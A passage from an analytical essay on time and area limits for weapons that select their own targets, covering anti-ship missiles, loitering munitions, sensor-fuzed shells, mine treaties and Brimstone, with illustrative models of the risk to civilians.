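Historians of the missile mostly blame targeting. The U.S. Naval Institute says that the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away at the time, and that a fast ship could move a significant distance while a subsonic missile was in flight. Filipoff reports a second argument, that the Navy's seekers were ill-suited to congested waters where hostile ships mixed with non-combatants. He cites *Cruise Missiles* (1995), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the United States Congress.

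Filipoff rejects both arguments. He writes that the Tomahawk would still have had a longer effective range than the Harpoon, however poorly the Navy could target it, and that a war with the Soviet Union could have meant fighting in the crowded Mediterranean or Baltic anyway. The first reply is reasonable. The second shows that the Navy might have needed such a missile in crowded water, but not that the seeker could tell a destroyer from a freighter there.

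Fear of hitting neutral ships was real, but it is hard to show that it decided the matter. It was part of a wider problem of identification that also worried people who cared only about sinking the target, since a missile that hit a neutral ship would fail to hit the intended one. The timing suggests that the loss of the missile's main target was another cause, because it happened just as the Navy was solving the targeting problem. Hess and Holland describe an improved satellite system that eventually reported every surface contact, including neutral ships, within seconds. By the time the fleet had all the equipment to use it, the Soviet navy was sending far fewer warships abroad and most Tomahawks had become land-attack weapons. The Navy remained interested in an anti-ship Tomahawk. GAO mentioned a proposed version that could attack both ships and land targets, and Filipoff says the Navy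 later planned to field a new anti-ship version in 2022.

### Where a ship can be after half an hour

Suppose somebody fixes a ship's position exactly and then loses sight of it. The ship can steam at up to 30 knots in any direction. After *t* hours it may be anywhere inside a circle with a radius of 30*t* nautical miles, and the area of that circle is

*A* = π(30*t*)².

The area grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay makes the area four times as large. Suppose also that neutral ships are scattered at random, averaging one per 200 square nautical miles. Both the speed and the density are illustrative. Real traffic may be almost absent in mid-ocean and far heavier in a strait.

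| Time since the last fix | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships expected | Chance of finding the target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 177 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 3.5 | 27% |
| 50 minutes | 25 | 1,963 | 9.8 | 10% |

The last column gives the chance of hitting the target with a missile that cannot tell ships apart and attacks the first one it finds, assuming every ship in the circle is equally likely to be found first. If the expected number of neutral ships is *N*, that chance is (1 − e^(−*N*))/*N*. No navy would knowingly fire such a missile into traffic, but the column shows how much the result depends on the seeker. After five minutes even a crude seeker would usually hit the right ship, but after half an hour the user depends almost entirely on the seeker's ability to reject the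 wrong ones.

Thirty minutes is a realistic flight time for a Tomahawk, which would cover about 245 nautical miles. The 50-minute row adds the 20-minute reporting delay that Hess and Holland describe. Even if a commander limits the flight to half an hour, the information about the target's position can be more than half an hour old when the missile arrives, because the ship has been moving since the sensor lost it, well before launch. With hourly updates, the fix could be older still. A Harpoon flying 60 nautical miles at a similar speed would arrive in about seven minutes, when the circle covers only 42 square nautical miles and contains an average of 0.2 neutral ships. Because of this short range, the Harpoon relied less than the Tomahawk on its seeker to avoid neutral ships.

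The circle is a worst case, because a ship reaches its edge only by steaming at full speed in a straight line. Intelligence staff usually have some idea of where a warship is going. If they know its heading to within 15 degrees either side, the 30-minute area shrinks to a twelfth of the circle, about 59 square nautical miles, containing 0.3 neutral ships on average. But their estimate of the heading can be wrong, and a captain who suspects an attack has good reason to turn. He may turn towards a shipping lane, where the density of ships is much higher than the average in the table. The missile's navigation errors also enlarge the search area.

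### How LRASM narrows the search

American aircraft now carry the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which can receive newer information during flight. This shrinks the circle, and the missile's seeker is also better at telling apart the ships that remain inside.

According to The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* (2024), the LRASM flies to the target area by satellite and inertial navigation, and a datalink can update it on threats. On arrival it switches to an imaging infrared seeker, which compares ships with a stored library of targets. It then aims at the most vulnerable part of the ship it has matched. The seeker emits no signal for the target to detect. Burgess (2024), in *Navy's Triton UAV to Provide Targeting for LRASM*, reports that the Navy also plans to upgrade its large Triton patrol drone to supply the missile with targeting information.

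In the first row of the table, a drone locates the target five minutes before the missile arrives, so the search area is 20 square nautical miles however long the missile has been in the air. Without that update, the search area keeps growing during the flight, and a better seeker has to compensate. The library should rule out most merchant ships, because their shapes differ from those of warships, but none of these accounts gives an error rate.

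Newer versions depend on updates even more because they fly farther. The War Zone puts the range of the original at 200 to 300 miles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives about 1,000 miles for the planned C-3 version, which can exchange information with satellites and has both radio-frequency and infrared seekers. The War Zone had earlier suggested a range closer to 600 miles. A Tomahawk would take about an hour and three quarters to fly 1,000 miles. By then, a 30-knot ship could be anywhere in an area of almost 9,000 square nautical miles, which would contain about 44 neutral ships at the density used above.

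An enemy would try to jam the link. Army Recognition's *U.S. Awards $53.1 Million to Lockheed Martin to Expand LRASM* repeats the manufacturer's description of a "semi-autonomous" missile that relies less on continuous outside guidance and stays effective despite jamming. That is a military advantage, but it also means the missile can continue its attack after it stops receiving the information that kept the circle small. Under the test Scharre applied to the Harpy and the HARM, the missile would count as "semi-autonomous" only if a person had chosen the particular ship.

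### Civilians driving into a fixed area

On land, the officer can set a fixed boundary, so the target's movements do not enlarge the area. But people can still cross the boundary after someone has checked what is inside.

Suppose that an area is empty of civilian vehicles when an officer activates a weapon, and that vehicles then arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. The rate is again illustrative. The chance of at least one arrival is

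*P* = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

| Time active | Arrivals expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| 9 hours | 1.8 | 83% |

IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours for the current Harpy. On a road so quiet that most observers would call it empty, a check that still holds after a quarter of an hour in 19 missions out of 20 will have failed after nine hours in five out of six.

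The expected number of arrivals here grows in proportion to time, rather than to its square as at sea, so halving the duration halves the expected number. Shrinking the area usually lowers the rate of arrivals, especially if the smaller area excludes a road or a village.

The risk depends as much on how often vehicles arrive as on how much time passes. On a busier road with two vehicles an hour, the chance of an arrival within 15 minutes is 39%. In a desert with one vehicle every hundred hours, the chance is only 9% over nine hours. A rule that limited only duration would therefore favor the 15 minutes on the road, even though the nine hours in the desert are much safer.

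### From entry to harm

The 83% figure is the chance that a vehicle enters the area, not the chance that the weapon hurts anybody. Most vehicles that enter an area of several square kilometres never come near the target. The weapon may strike before they arrive or after they leave, and it may find no target at all. To work out the chance of harm, an officer also has to estimate when the strike will happen, where the people will be then and how far the blast will reach.

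The risk depends heavily on how long people stay. Suppose every vehicle in the example drives through in half an hour. The chance that at least one is inside the area at a given moment rises to about 10% in the first half hour and then stays there, because vehicles leave as fast as others arrive. For a weapon that strikes once and hits the right target, that 10% is a better starting point than the 83%, and a nine-hour mission is hardly riskier than a one-hour mission. After 30 minutes, however, the check before launch is no longer useful, and the officer is relying wholly on the average traffic.

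If the vehicles carry families looking for shelter, the families may stay. If they do, the chance that somebody is present rises with the chance that a vehicle has entered, to 33% after two hours and 83% after nine. A long duration is therefore much more dangerous where people settle than where they pass through.

False triggers add up differently, because every vehicle that passes the sensor is a new opportunity for a mistake, even if it stays only a minute. If one vehicle in ten looked enough like the target to trigger a strike, the chance of such a vehicle arriving would be about 4% in two hours and 16% in nine. This risk matters far more for a weapon that identifies targets by shape or heat than for one that homes in on radar.

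The assumption of independent arrivals is the weakest part of the model, because displaced families often travel in groups. If the same average traffic came in convoys of five, a convoy would arrive every 25 hours on average, and the chance of one arriving within nine hours would be 30%, compared with 83% for vehicles arriving independently. An officer who considered only the chance of entry would misjudge the risk, because the expected number of vehicles is still 1.8 and a strike near a convoy could kill many more people than a strike near one car.

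The rate also changes over time because fighting makes people move, as it has near real front lines. Suppose the road carries 0.2 vehicles an hour during the first hour of a two-hour mission, then shelling starts in the next village and the rate jumps to two an hour. The chance of at least one arrival over the two hours becomes 89%, compared with 33% if the rate had stayed at 0.2. The officer's own side may have started the shelling. The officer could not predict this jump from records of peacetime traffic, and a short mission gives no protection if it coincides with the attack that makes people move.

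Enemies may also adapt. A radar crew that expects a loitering munition can park beside the one road that refugees use, so that arrivals are no longer spread randomly around the target. This could also deter an attacker who is watching, which may be the crew's purpose. Drivers may have the opposite effect by avoiding a road once they learn that weapons circle above it. An average rate would hide both effects, and they may not cancel out, so the percentages are unreliable as forecasts.

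### What a recall link changes

A recall link does not change the chance that a vehicle enters the area, only the chance that somebody prevents the strike that might follow. In the nine-hour example, if the link works but nobody is watching the area, there is still an 83% chance that a vehicle will enter and no one will act.

Suppose an observer spots four out of five arrivals in time and the link works nine times out of ten. Then 72% of arrivals lead to a timely recall. If the first timely warning ends the mission, the chance of an arrival that nobody acts on falls from 83% to 23% over nine hours, and from 33% to 9% over two. The improvement is large, but if no target appeared, nearly three in four of the nine-hour missions would end in a recall, on a road with one vehicle every five hours. Commanders would be tempted to ignore some warnings or to ask observers for more certainty, and either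 would lower the 72%.

How quickly a warning must arrive depends on the weapon. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, describes a two-way satellite link on the later land-attack Tomahawks. Such a link would have done little for the anti-ship missile in its early years, when reports took 20 minutes or more to reach the crew. The missile flew at 490 knots, or about eight nautical miles a minute. If a freighter had sailed into the search area, the missile could easily have hit it before the crew found out. The later satellite system cut the reporting delay to seconds, which would have made a recall link worth having.

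The 72% figure is also calculated as if the observer and the link failed independently. But one jammer may cut both the drone's video and the signal to the weapon, and jamming is most likely to start when an attack begins, which is also when people start to flee.

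## Sensor-fuzed munitions and mines: limits of seconds and limits of months

A crew cannot recall a sensor-fuzed artillery shell after firing it. The shell carries submunitions, small munitions that search for armoured vehicles as they fall, and the search ends within seconds, when they reach the ground. A land mine also works unsupervised, but it can remain active for months or even decades. These are close to the shortest and longest periods for which armies leave a weapon to select its own targets, and states have written treaty rules for both types of weapon.

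### Four seconds above a patch of ground

Two such shells are the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS. Each fits a standard 155-millimetre howitzer and holds two submunitions. According to BAE Systems, which makes BONUS, the shell releases both submunitions above the target area, and each searches for its own target. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its tilted sensor sweeps the ground. When it detects a vehicle, it fires a metal slug down through the roof, where armour is thin.

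A briefing by the maker, published by the American defence industry association NDIA (2002), gives enough figures to reconstruct the search. A BONUS submunition starts searching at a height of 175 metres, where its sensor traces a circle 200 metres across. It falls at 45 metres a second and spins 15 times a second, so the search lasts about 3.9 seconds (175/45) and takes some 58 turns. The submunition drops three metres with each turn, and because the sensor keeps the same angle, the radius of the circle shrinks by about 1.7 metres (3 × 100/175), which matches the scan spacing in the briefing. The sensor therefore spirals inward from the rim to the centre, covering about 32,000 square metres, or four and a half football pitches.

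The warhead fires as soon as the sensor detects a target, so on this geometry the submunition attacks the first matching vehicle its spiral crosses, even if a more important one stands nearer the centre. A seven-metre vehicle spans about four turns of the spiral, which take a little over a quarter of a second.

SMArt 155 uses radar as well as infrared and descends more slowly, under a parachute. Its maker, Diehl BGT Defence (2008), gives a starting height of 150 metres and a scanned area of about 35,000 square metres. Even if it fell at a quarter of the speed of BONUS, its search would last only about 13 seconds.

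The gun crew's information is older than that, because somebody must have located the vehicles before the crew fired, and the shell then takes a minute or two to fly up to 35 kilometres. General Dynamics (2017), which markets SMArt in the United States, advertises it for use against targets with "large target location errors", meaning vehicles whose position the crew knows only roughly. Like a Harpy crew, the gun crew relies on the sensor to find the vehicle, but within a far smaller space. Multiplying the area in square kilometres by the time in minutes gave 48,000 for the officer in the radar example, and gives about 0.002 for one BONUS submunition.

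Because the search is so short that little can enter the area during it, the main danger is of hitting something already there. An armoured ambulance, one of the attacker's own tanks, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender may match the target profile as well as an enemy tank does. A lorry with a hot engine could also cause a false trigger if the sensor distinguishes vehicles too coarsely. Shortening the search would not prevent these strikes. The firing crew can avoid them only by knowing what is in the search area before firing.

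### Five tests for staying outside the cluster munition ban

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, because they hit everything across a wide area and leave duds that kill people later. SMArt 155 and BONUS also release submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
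- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The conditions on number and weight rule out the small grenades that older shells and rockets scatter by the dozen or the hundred. Because the weapon must engage a single target object, a sensor has to pick one out, and the weapon cannot just scatter explosives over an area. Self-destruction disposes of a submunition that finds no target. BONUS submunitions destroy themselves on impact or when a timer runs out. Self-deactivation is a backup in which an essential part, usually a battery, runs down permanently so that the fuze can no longer fire.

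The article does not limit how long a submunition may search or how large an area it may scan, and it does not require a person to have chosen the vehicle. It also sets no maximum failure rate. All five conditions concern the weapon's design. The United States, which has not joined the convention, has instead used a performance standard, with the goal of leaving less than 1% of submunitions unexploded. The U.S. Army's *The king of battle gets stronger* acknowledges that the grenade-carrying rounds in the Army's stockpile did not meet this goal, and presents sensor-fuzed shells as a more capable development of the same idea.

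### Failures of the CBU-105 in Yemen

The best field evidence about failures concerns the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American aircraft bomb made by Textron. The bomb releases ten canisters, each designed to eject four "Skeet" warheads that search for vehicles. Its 40 warheads exceed the convention's limit on number, however good its sensors are. The World (2015) reported that the bomb's safeguards had once seemed to keep it outside the ban, but that weapons experts and campaigners regarded it as a cluster bomb.

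In a company information sheet quoted by Truthout, Textron claimed that its sensor-fuzed weapon's two redundant self-destruct modes and timed self-deactivation mode would together leave "a clean battlefield". American export guidance from 2011, cited by Human Rights Watch (2015), called the weapon the only cluster munition with a submunition that met the reliability standard. The United States sold it to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on the condition that they not use it in civilian areas.

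After a Saudi-led coalition dropped the bombs in Yemen, investigators found canisters on the ground with warheads still in them. Photographs show such canisters from separate attacks in 2015, and Human Rights Watch (2016) published another example, with two warheads attached, from an attack on a cement factory's quarry in Amran on 15 February 2016. After an attack near the village of al-Amar in April 2015, a resident went to see what had come down by parachute and worried that children would play with it. Human Rights Watch confirmed that a local hospital had treated several people injured in an attack there.

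These finds do not give a failure rate, because nobody counted the warheads that worked. At the claimed rate of less than 1%, which Human Rights Watch attributes to the American government, a bomb with 40 warheads would leave fewer than 0.4 duds on average, so a handful of duds after several attacks does not disprove the claim. The way the warheads failed is more informative than the number of duds, because two stuck in one canister failed together, and a single earlier fault may have kept all their separate safety modes from starting. Redundant timers inside a warhead protect against a broken timer, but they may not help if the canister fails to release the warhead. The photographs cannot show whether the batteries had run down. If they had, the warheads may have been less dangerous than they looked.

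The terms of sale limited the areas where buyers could use the bomb, but this limit also failed to keep it away from people. Human Rights Watch found that Saudi Arabia had used the weapons near civilian areas.

### The one-hour rule at sea

Time limits on unattended weapons date back to at least 1907. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines, some of which drifted into shipping lanes and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the war. States responded with the eighth Hague Convention, which forbids unanchored contact mines, which explode when a hull strikes them, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

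Limiting how long a drifting mine stays live also limits the area it can reach. In a one-knot current, the mine moves one nautical mile in an hour, so the officer who lays it can reasonably check the water it will cross. If it stayed live for 30 days, it could drift 720 nautical miles.

The rules are looser for anchored mines that stay in place. A navy must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If it stops watching them, it must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. These duties leave much to the navy's judgment. The convention's wording also covers only contact mines, whereas many later sea mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure without contact.

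Laying mines from a distance makes even the duty to warn harder to fulfil. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S. Held Exotic And Highly Concerning Rocket-Delivered Sea Mines*, describe weapons that can lay a minefield by rocket, and they consider the southern route through the Strait of Hormuz at great risk. A navy can only warn others about mines whose positions it knows, and a crew that fires mines into a strait from the shore is likely to know their positions less exactly than a crew that lowers them over a ship's stern.

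### Fences, guards and timers on land

Amended Protocol II of 1996, an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has the most detailed rules for land mines. A force that lays anti-personnel mines by hand may use mines with no timer if it marks the edge of the minefield, has military personnel monitor the area, and puts up a fence or other barrier that keeps civilians out. It must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces agree to take over these duties. If it does not protect the area in this way, it must use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves.

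The protocol exempts a force that the enemy has driven out of an area, if losing the area makes compliance impossible. This is understandable, because a force cannot maintain a fence in territory the enemy controls. But armies often lay mines to protect positions that an enemy may overrun, so the exception applies in one of the situations where they most want mines.

Forces can also scatter mines from aircraft, rockets or artillery. They can rarely fence mines that land in enemy territory, and the protocol always requires timers for scattered anti-personnel mines. These mines must be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine 120 days after landing. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires comparable features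 only "to the extent feasible". The force must record where it delivered the mines, and it must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit.

### What the limits allow for 10,000 mines

Suppose a force scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, all of which activate, and the mines just meet the standard.

| Time after delivery | Most that may remain unexploded | Most that may still work |
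|---|---|---|
| Before day 30 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 120 | 1,000 | 10 |

If 1,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable at least 99% of them, or 990. Those 990 still contain explosives and look the same from outside as the ten that work. Neither deminers nor farmers can tell them apart, so all 1,000 can keep a field out of use.

Multiplying the number of live mines by the days they stay live gives a rough measure of the danger. For 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 300,000 mine-days in the first 30 days. The 1,000 mines still live after that may add 90,000 by day 120, and ten that remain live for another 20 years add about 73,000. Almost two-thirds of the 463,000 total comes from mines working as designed. The same 10,000 mines with no timer would add up to 73 million mine-days over 20 years, more than 150 times as many.

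The comparison assumes that timed mines fail no more often than the standard allows, which may understate their danger. It also counts every mine as live for the full 30 days, which overstates the danger if a user sets the timer for a shorter period, such as four hours. Even so, it shows why both sides of the later argument over a ban had a point. Timers can remove nearly all of the danger that remains after a war, but they don't reduce the danger while the minefield is active, when people may be fleeing through the area.

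### How timers and fences have performed

Self-destruct timers have not always worked as intended. According to a note by Armament Research Services in the Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of identified munitions, the Russian PFM-1S anti-personnel mine should self-destruct after 40 hours but may stay active far longer, and these mines are known to explode at random for weeks. The note is a warning from specialists and gives no failure rate. A mine that explodes on the twentieth day has exceeded its 40-hour limit but still meets the protocol's 30-day standard.

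The evidence on American mines is closer to a count. According to a 2002 GAO report on their use in the 1991 Gulf War, American forces laid about 118,000 scatterable mines with self-destruct features, and a contractor that cleared one sector of Kuwait reported well over a thousand of them unexploded. States later agreed on a standard of one in a thousand, which would be 118 of all the mines laid. But that standard counts only activated mines that still work, while the contractor counted all unexploded mines, including any that had never activated or had dead batteries. The contractor's count therefore shows that a minefield may need dangerous, expensive clearance even after every timer should have run out, but not that over a thousand mines were still live.

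A self-destruct mechanism creates its own hazard, because the mine explodes when its set time runs out even if someone is beside it. The issue arose in Iran in March 2026, when Iranian media showed what looked like American BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines in a village near the city of Shiraz. TWZ, a defence news site, relayed a report by the Iranian agency Tasnim that several people had died. CBS News could not verify the images, and U.S. Central Command declined to say whether it had used the mines. The research group Bellingcat cited three independent weapons experts who recognised the type, and the United States was the only party to the war known to possess it. American use is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

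The BLU-91/B mine detects large vehicles by the disturbance they make in the surrounding magnetic field. It has three self-destruct delays, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal, and Bellingcat reports that it arms two minutes after delivery. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that vehicles other than tanks could set it off. According to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'*, a news report sympathetic to the campaign against mines, one dispenser can spread up to 94 mines over an area nearly half a mile wide, and a man reportedly died when he picked up a mine near his car. If so, neither the time limit nor the vehicle sensor stopped the mine from killing a person instead of hitting a vehicle.

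Fences can work well when somebody maintains them. Argentina mined parts of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and British forces fenced off the minefields. No civilian casualties were reported in the nearly 40 years before clearance finished in 2020. But the islands have few inhabitants, a stable government and plenty of other land. In a poor farming district, people may need the fenced field or the fence wire, and an army that has moved on will not replace missing warning signs.

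### Casualties in 2025

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts casualties each year in its *Landmine Monitor*. The 2026 edition records at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that this was 10% more than in 2024. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, a Russian-language report on the same data, lists 1,955 killed, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. It also reports that the count fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022, then began to rise again.

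Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents use mines widely, had the most casualties at 1,891. Syria came next with 1,602, an increase of more than half. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a Monitor researcher, who calls Syria "a post-war crisis" driven by people going home. Many of the Syrian mines are still in place even though any military reason for them has lapsed.

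These numbers do not measure how well self-destructing mines perform. They include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* attributes 1,530 casualties to improvised mines that the victims set off, more than to any other type of device. The people who build such mines are unlikely to follow a protocol's technical annex. A defender of timers could fairly say that most of this harm comes from weapons the 1996 rules already forbid. The campaign would answer that rules which permit some anti-personnel mines have a poor record of preventing the others.

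### Why most states chose a ban

Barely a year after the protocol was adopted, most of the world's states decided that it was not enough. In the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, they agreed never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, with or without timers. The ICRC presents this as a move from restrictions and precautions to full prohibition, in response to the indiscriminate effects of mines that their victims detonate.

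The case rested mainly on how such a mine selects its target. A pressure fuze responds to weight, so it cannot distinguish between a soldier, a wounded soldier and a farmer. Limiting the mine's life to 30 days reduces the number of people who may step on it but does not change how it selects them. Keeping civilians out would solve this, but it requires fences, maps and guards, which were missing in many of the wars that left the worst contamination. Governments and rebels in Cambodia and Angola laid mines for years with poor records or none.

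Another argument for banning timed mines was practical. If they had remained legal, inspectors would have had to examine fuzes and test data to tell lawful stockpiles from unlawful ones, and states with advanced industries could have kept their mines while asking poorer states to give up cheaper ones. Under a total ban, any stock of anti-personnel mines beyond the few allowed for training is a violation.

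The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine that a soldier fires by remote control on seeing an enemy approach may contain the same explosive and throw the same fragments, but it falls outside this definition because the soldier decides when to strike. Anti-vehicle mines are also outside the treaty, even if they have devices that explode when somebody tries to move them.

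The United States refused to sign after failing to win exceptions. It wanted to keep mines in Korea, where it expected them to slow a sudden invasion. It also wanted to keep the timed anti-personnel mines that it packed with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines by hand. Its officials argued that long-lived mines, not American mines with short timers, had caused the humanitarian crisis. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out and accepted the 1996 protocol instead. All four held that mines are cheap, that they help an outnumbered defender, and that an army can use them responsibly.

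The American argument is strong on lasting contamination, as the 150-fold difference in mine-days suggests. It is weaker on the period when the mines are active, because a timer set for the fifteenth day does not protect a child who enters the minefield on the second. The military argument is harder to settle. Mines slow attackers, but how much an army would lose without anti-personnel mines depends on what else it has. A 1996 ICRC study of past wars concluded that the limited military value of these mines did not outweigh the suffering they caused, but armies facing a much larger neighbour have tended to judge otherwise.

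### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

That second judgment has gained support in Europe. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have become the first states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the rising toll partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The treaty still binds 162 states, and Lebanon joined during a conflict.

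Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers. Polish officials have said that they might mine the national frontier and export some of the mines to allied states. Finland expects to start making a million of its own in 2028. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, asks how mines could protect anyone from drones, which now dominate the fighting in Ukraine. But mines can still hinder ground troops, who have to cross land to take it, though governments might get more defence by spending the money on something else.

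Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead of withdrawing, because the treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. The Monitor calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has used and produced anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has also used mines.

American policy has reversed as well. President Biden adopted many of the treaty's provisions in 2022, then approved mines for Ukraine in 2024. Common Dreams reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in December 2025 allowing American forces to use anti-personnel mines in any conflict zone.

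The five European states remain parties to Amended Protocol II after leaving the treaty, so its requirements for fences, guards and timers, which most states judged inadequate in 1997, are again the main rules on their anti-personnel mines. A minefield on a quiet, closely guarded border could satisfy those rules for years. The greater risk would come in a war, when guards may have to retreat and people in border villages may have to flee. If Poland scattered all 15 million mines from the air and every one activated, the one-in-a-thousand standard would allow 15,000 of them to still work after 120 days.

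### Short searches, long waits and the kind of target

A shell that searches for four seconds and a mine that stays active for months differ in what triggers them as well as in duration. The shell responds to an armoured vehicle and the mine to anybody's weight, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to duration alone. Changing one feature at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes.

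Suppose a shell released submunitions that searched for people instead of tanks, still for only four seconds. They would be unlikely to harm civilians over an empty hillside, because almost nobody could walk in during that time, but over a village they would attack whoever was outdoors. The short search protects only people who would have arrived later. A person's body also does not reliably show whether he is a soldier or has just surrendered.

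Suppose a mine responds only to heavy vehicles and stays live for a year. Someone on foot can usually pass, but a bus or a loaded tractor may weigh enough to set it off. If a tractor uses a track once a week, the chance that it passes within a given four seconds is about one in 150,000. Over 30 days, it will pass about four times. A Harpy looking for radars is less likely to come across a civilian object that matches its target, so it can search for longer over empty land.

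Treaty law depends more on what a weapon targets than on how long it operates. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids an anti-personnel mine with a four-hour timer but not an anti-vehicle mine that can last for decades. The reasons for this are only partly humanitarian, since armies also valued anti-vehicle mines more and would have resisted a ban on them more strongly. The ICRC nevertheless draws on this precedent in proposing new law that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however briefly they operate, and restrict the rest through limits that include duration and area.

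## Brimstone, Harop and Patriot: adding a person who can stop the attack

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that can search an area of ground for vehicles by itself. Its search is similar to a Harpy's search for radar signals, but lasts seconds instead of hours. The Royal Air Force (RAF) ordered Brimstone as a weapon that would need no help after launch. Little more than three years after it entered service, the RAF was paying for a new seeker that would let a person choose the target.

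### Start, stop and self-destruct

In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, Mulholland (2006), the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, told an American industry audience how crews would use the Brimstone missile. The RAF wanted a missile that required little work from the crew, could destroy several vehicles in one pass, and worked by day or night in any weather. One jet could carry twelve of them.

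Each shot has settings for the target's position, the distances at which the missile starts and stops searching, the distance at which it destroys itself, and the attack mode. The missile flies with its search off until it reaches the start distance. Its radar then sweeps the ground ahead and to either side, and software compares the echoes with those of armoured vehicles. If an echo matches, the missile tracks and attacks its source. If the missile reaches the stop distance without a match, it flies on to the set distance and destroys itself.

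CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the area the missile searches a "kill box" and says that crews use this mode against targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight. According to Army Technology, the missile does not search for targets until it has passed a given point, so a crew can fire it over friendly troops.

Brimstone flies faster than sound, or more than about 340 metres a second, so it would cross a search zone two kilometres long in under six seconds. Its area limit is also stricter than the Harpy's, because Brimstone stops searching at one line and destroys itself at another, while the Harpy's area may determine only where the aircraft circles.

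The attack modes distribute missiles among targets. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same ground. In an area attack, up to twelve missiles search different zones around the target position. In a column attack, each missile counts along the line of vehicles to select a different one, so that they do not all hit the lead vehicle. The count can go wrong if the column contains a vehicle the crew did not expect. For example, if a vehicle with a similar radar echo pulls in from a side road, the missile assigned to the third tank may hit that vehicle instead.

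In 2005 trials, the RAF fired 22 Brimstones at stationary and moving targets and recorded 21 hits. The trials are good evidence that the missile can find and hit armour, but they provide little evidence about the risk to bystanders, because Mulholland did not mention any civilian vehicles in the search areas.

### Why the RAF added a laser

The RAF had bought Brimstone to use against massed formations of enemy tanks, but its opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan had none. Insurgents there travelled in pickups, on motorcycles and on foot, as civilians did. A missile that recognised only tanks would have been useless against them, and making it recognise pickups would have led it to attack farmers too.

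In June 2008 Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, the head of the RAF, confirmed that the missile would get a second type of seeker through an urgent purchase for current operations. He said it would "provide more capability against the targets we’re up against at the moment" (FlightGlobal, 2008). The Ministry of Defence said the aim was to make existing weapons more suitable for the environment in which they were operating.

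Both official explanations are about usefulness. FlightGlobal itself added that a "man-in-the-loop" function would reduce the risk of targeting errors and collateral damage. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a missile that cannot distinguish an insurgent's pickup from a farmer's is of little use to an air force that must avoid hitting the farmer.

The official statements support only the conclusion that the RAF found the radar-only missile poorly suited to the war in Afghanistan. A common account of Brimstone also claims that British rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, ruled out the autonomous mode there. This is plausible, but neither Torpy nor the ministry said it, and governments seldom publish such rules.

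In a parliamentary exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a member asked what would prevent a sensor-fuzed munition in automatic mode from confusing a civilian target with a military one. The ministry replied that discrimination, proportionality and precautions are handled in the targeting process and not by the weapon. This general position is close to the Dutch councils' argument about the wider loop. The ministry's position does not rule out the autonomous mode anywhere, but it leaves commanders free to forbid it in a particular theatre.

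With laser guidance, an aircrew or a soldier on the ground points a laser at one object, and the Brimstone missile homes in on the reflection. Because a person has picked that object, Brimstone is not an autonomous weapon system in this mode. The person can also divert the missile onto empty ground by moving the laser spot during the flight.

The RAF used the dual-mode version in Afghanistan and Libya, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks*. In Libya, government forces also had tanks in open desert, which were much more like the targets the RAF had originally planned for. In September 2011, Tornado jets reportedly fired about two dozen of the older radar-only missiles at a group of armoured vehicles near the southern town of Sebha.

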